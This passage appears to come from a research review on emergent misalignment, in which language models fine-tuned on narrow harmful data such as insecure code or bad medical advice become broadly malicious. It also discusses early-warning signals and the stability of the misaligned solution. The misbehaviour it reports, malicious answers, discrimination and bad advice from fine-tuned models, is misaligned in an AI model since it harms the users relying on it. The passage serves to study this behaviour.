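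A single rate also merges behaviours that may change at different points. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on the eight standard questions was zero, but discrimination had risen by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Two models with the same rate typically differed by 0.28 on this scale in the behaviour where they differed most. However, a single common factor explained 77.5 per cent of the variation across behaviours. This mildly supports describing the disposition with one variable, though it comes from comparing models and not from following one model through training.

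Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, avoided the cut-off by tracking average scores from 0 to 100 every two steps in a model with 7 billion weights. On strongly harmful medical data, the score for malicious answers began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and reached 47 by step 20, so the steepness does not always come from a cut-off. But the data had changed all at once at step 0, and a system without a bifurcation can also move quickly after a large change in its conditions.

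One proposed early warning is an increase in invented facts, because the hallucination score rose before the malice score. The reported lead was 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, which is impossible for an onset at step 16. On mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, so the warning would have been a false alarm.

### A stable state that disappears

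*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is brittle. Models trained on different harmful datasets developed the same internal direction for general misalignment. The researchers could also train a model to give bad advice only on the trained topic, but they had to add a KL divergence term to the loss, which penalises differences between two sets of output probabilities. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better.

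This need not conflict with the retraining cycles. Soligo and colleagues compare the two solutions as ways of fitting harmful data, whereas Rao and colleagues changed the data. The deepest valley in the landscape with harmful examples can disappear once safe examples replace them.

"Stable" may also mean something different here. If a solution withstands disturbances because its loss hardly rises when the weights move, the loss surface around it is flat, and under gradient flow the weights return to it slowly. Early-warning signals are based on the speed of this return, so by that measure the general solution would be the less resilient of the two. Neither study trained a misaligned model on mixtures of harmful and safe data to find the proportion at which it stops being misaligned.
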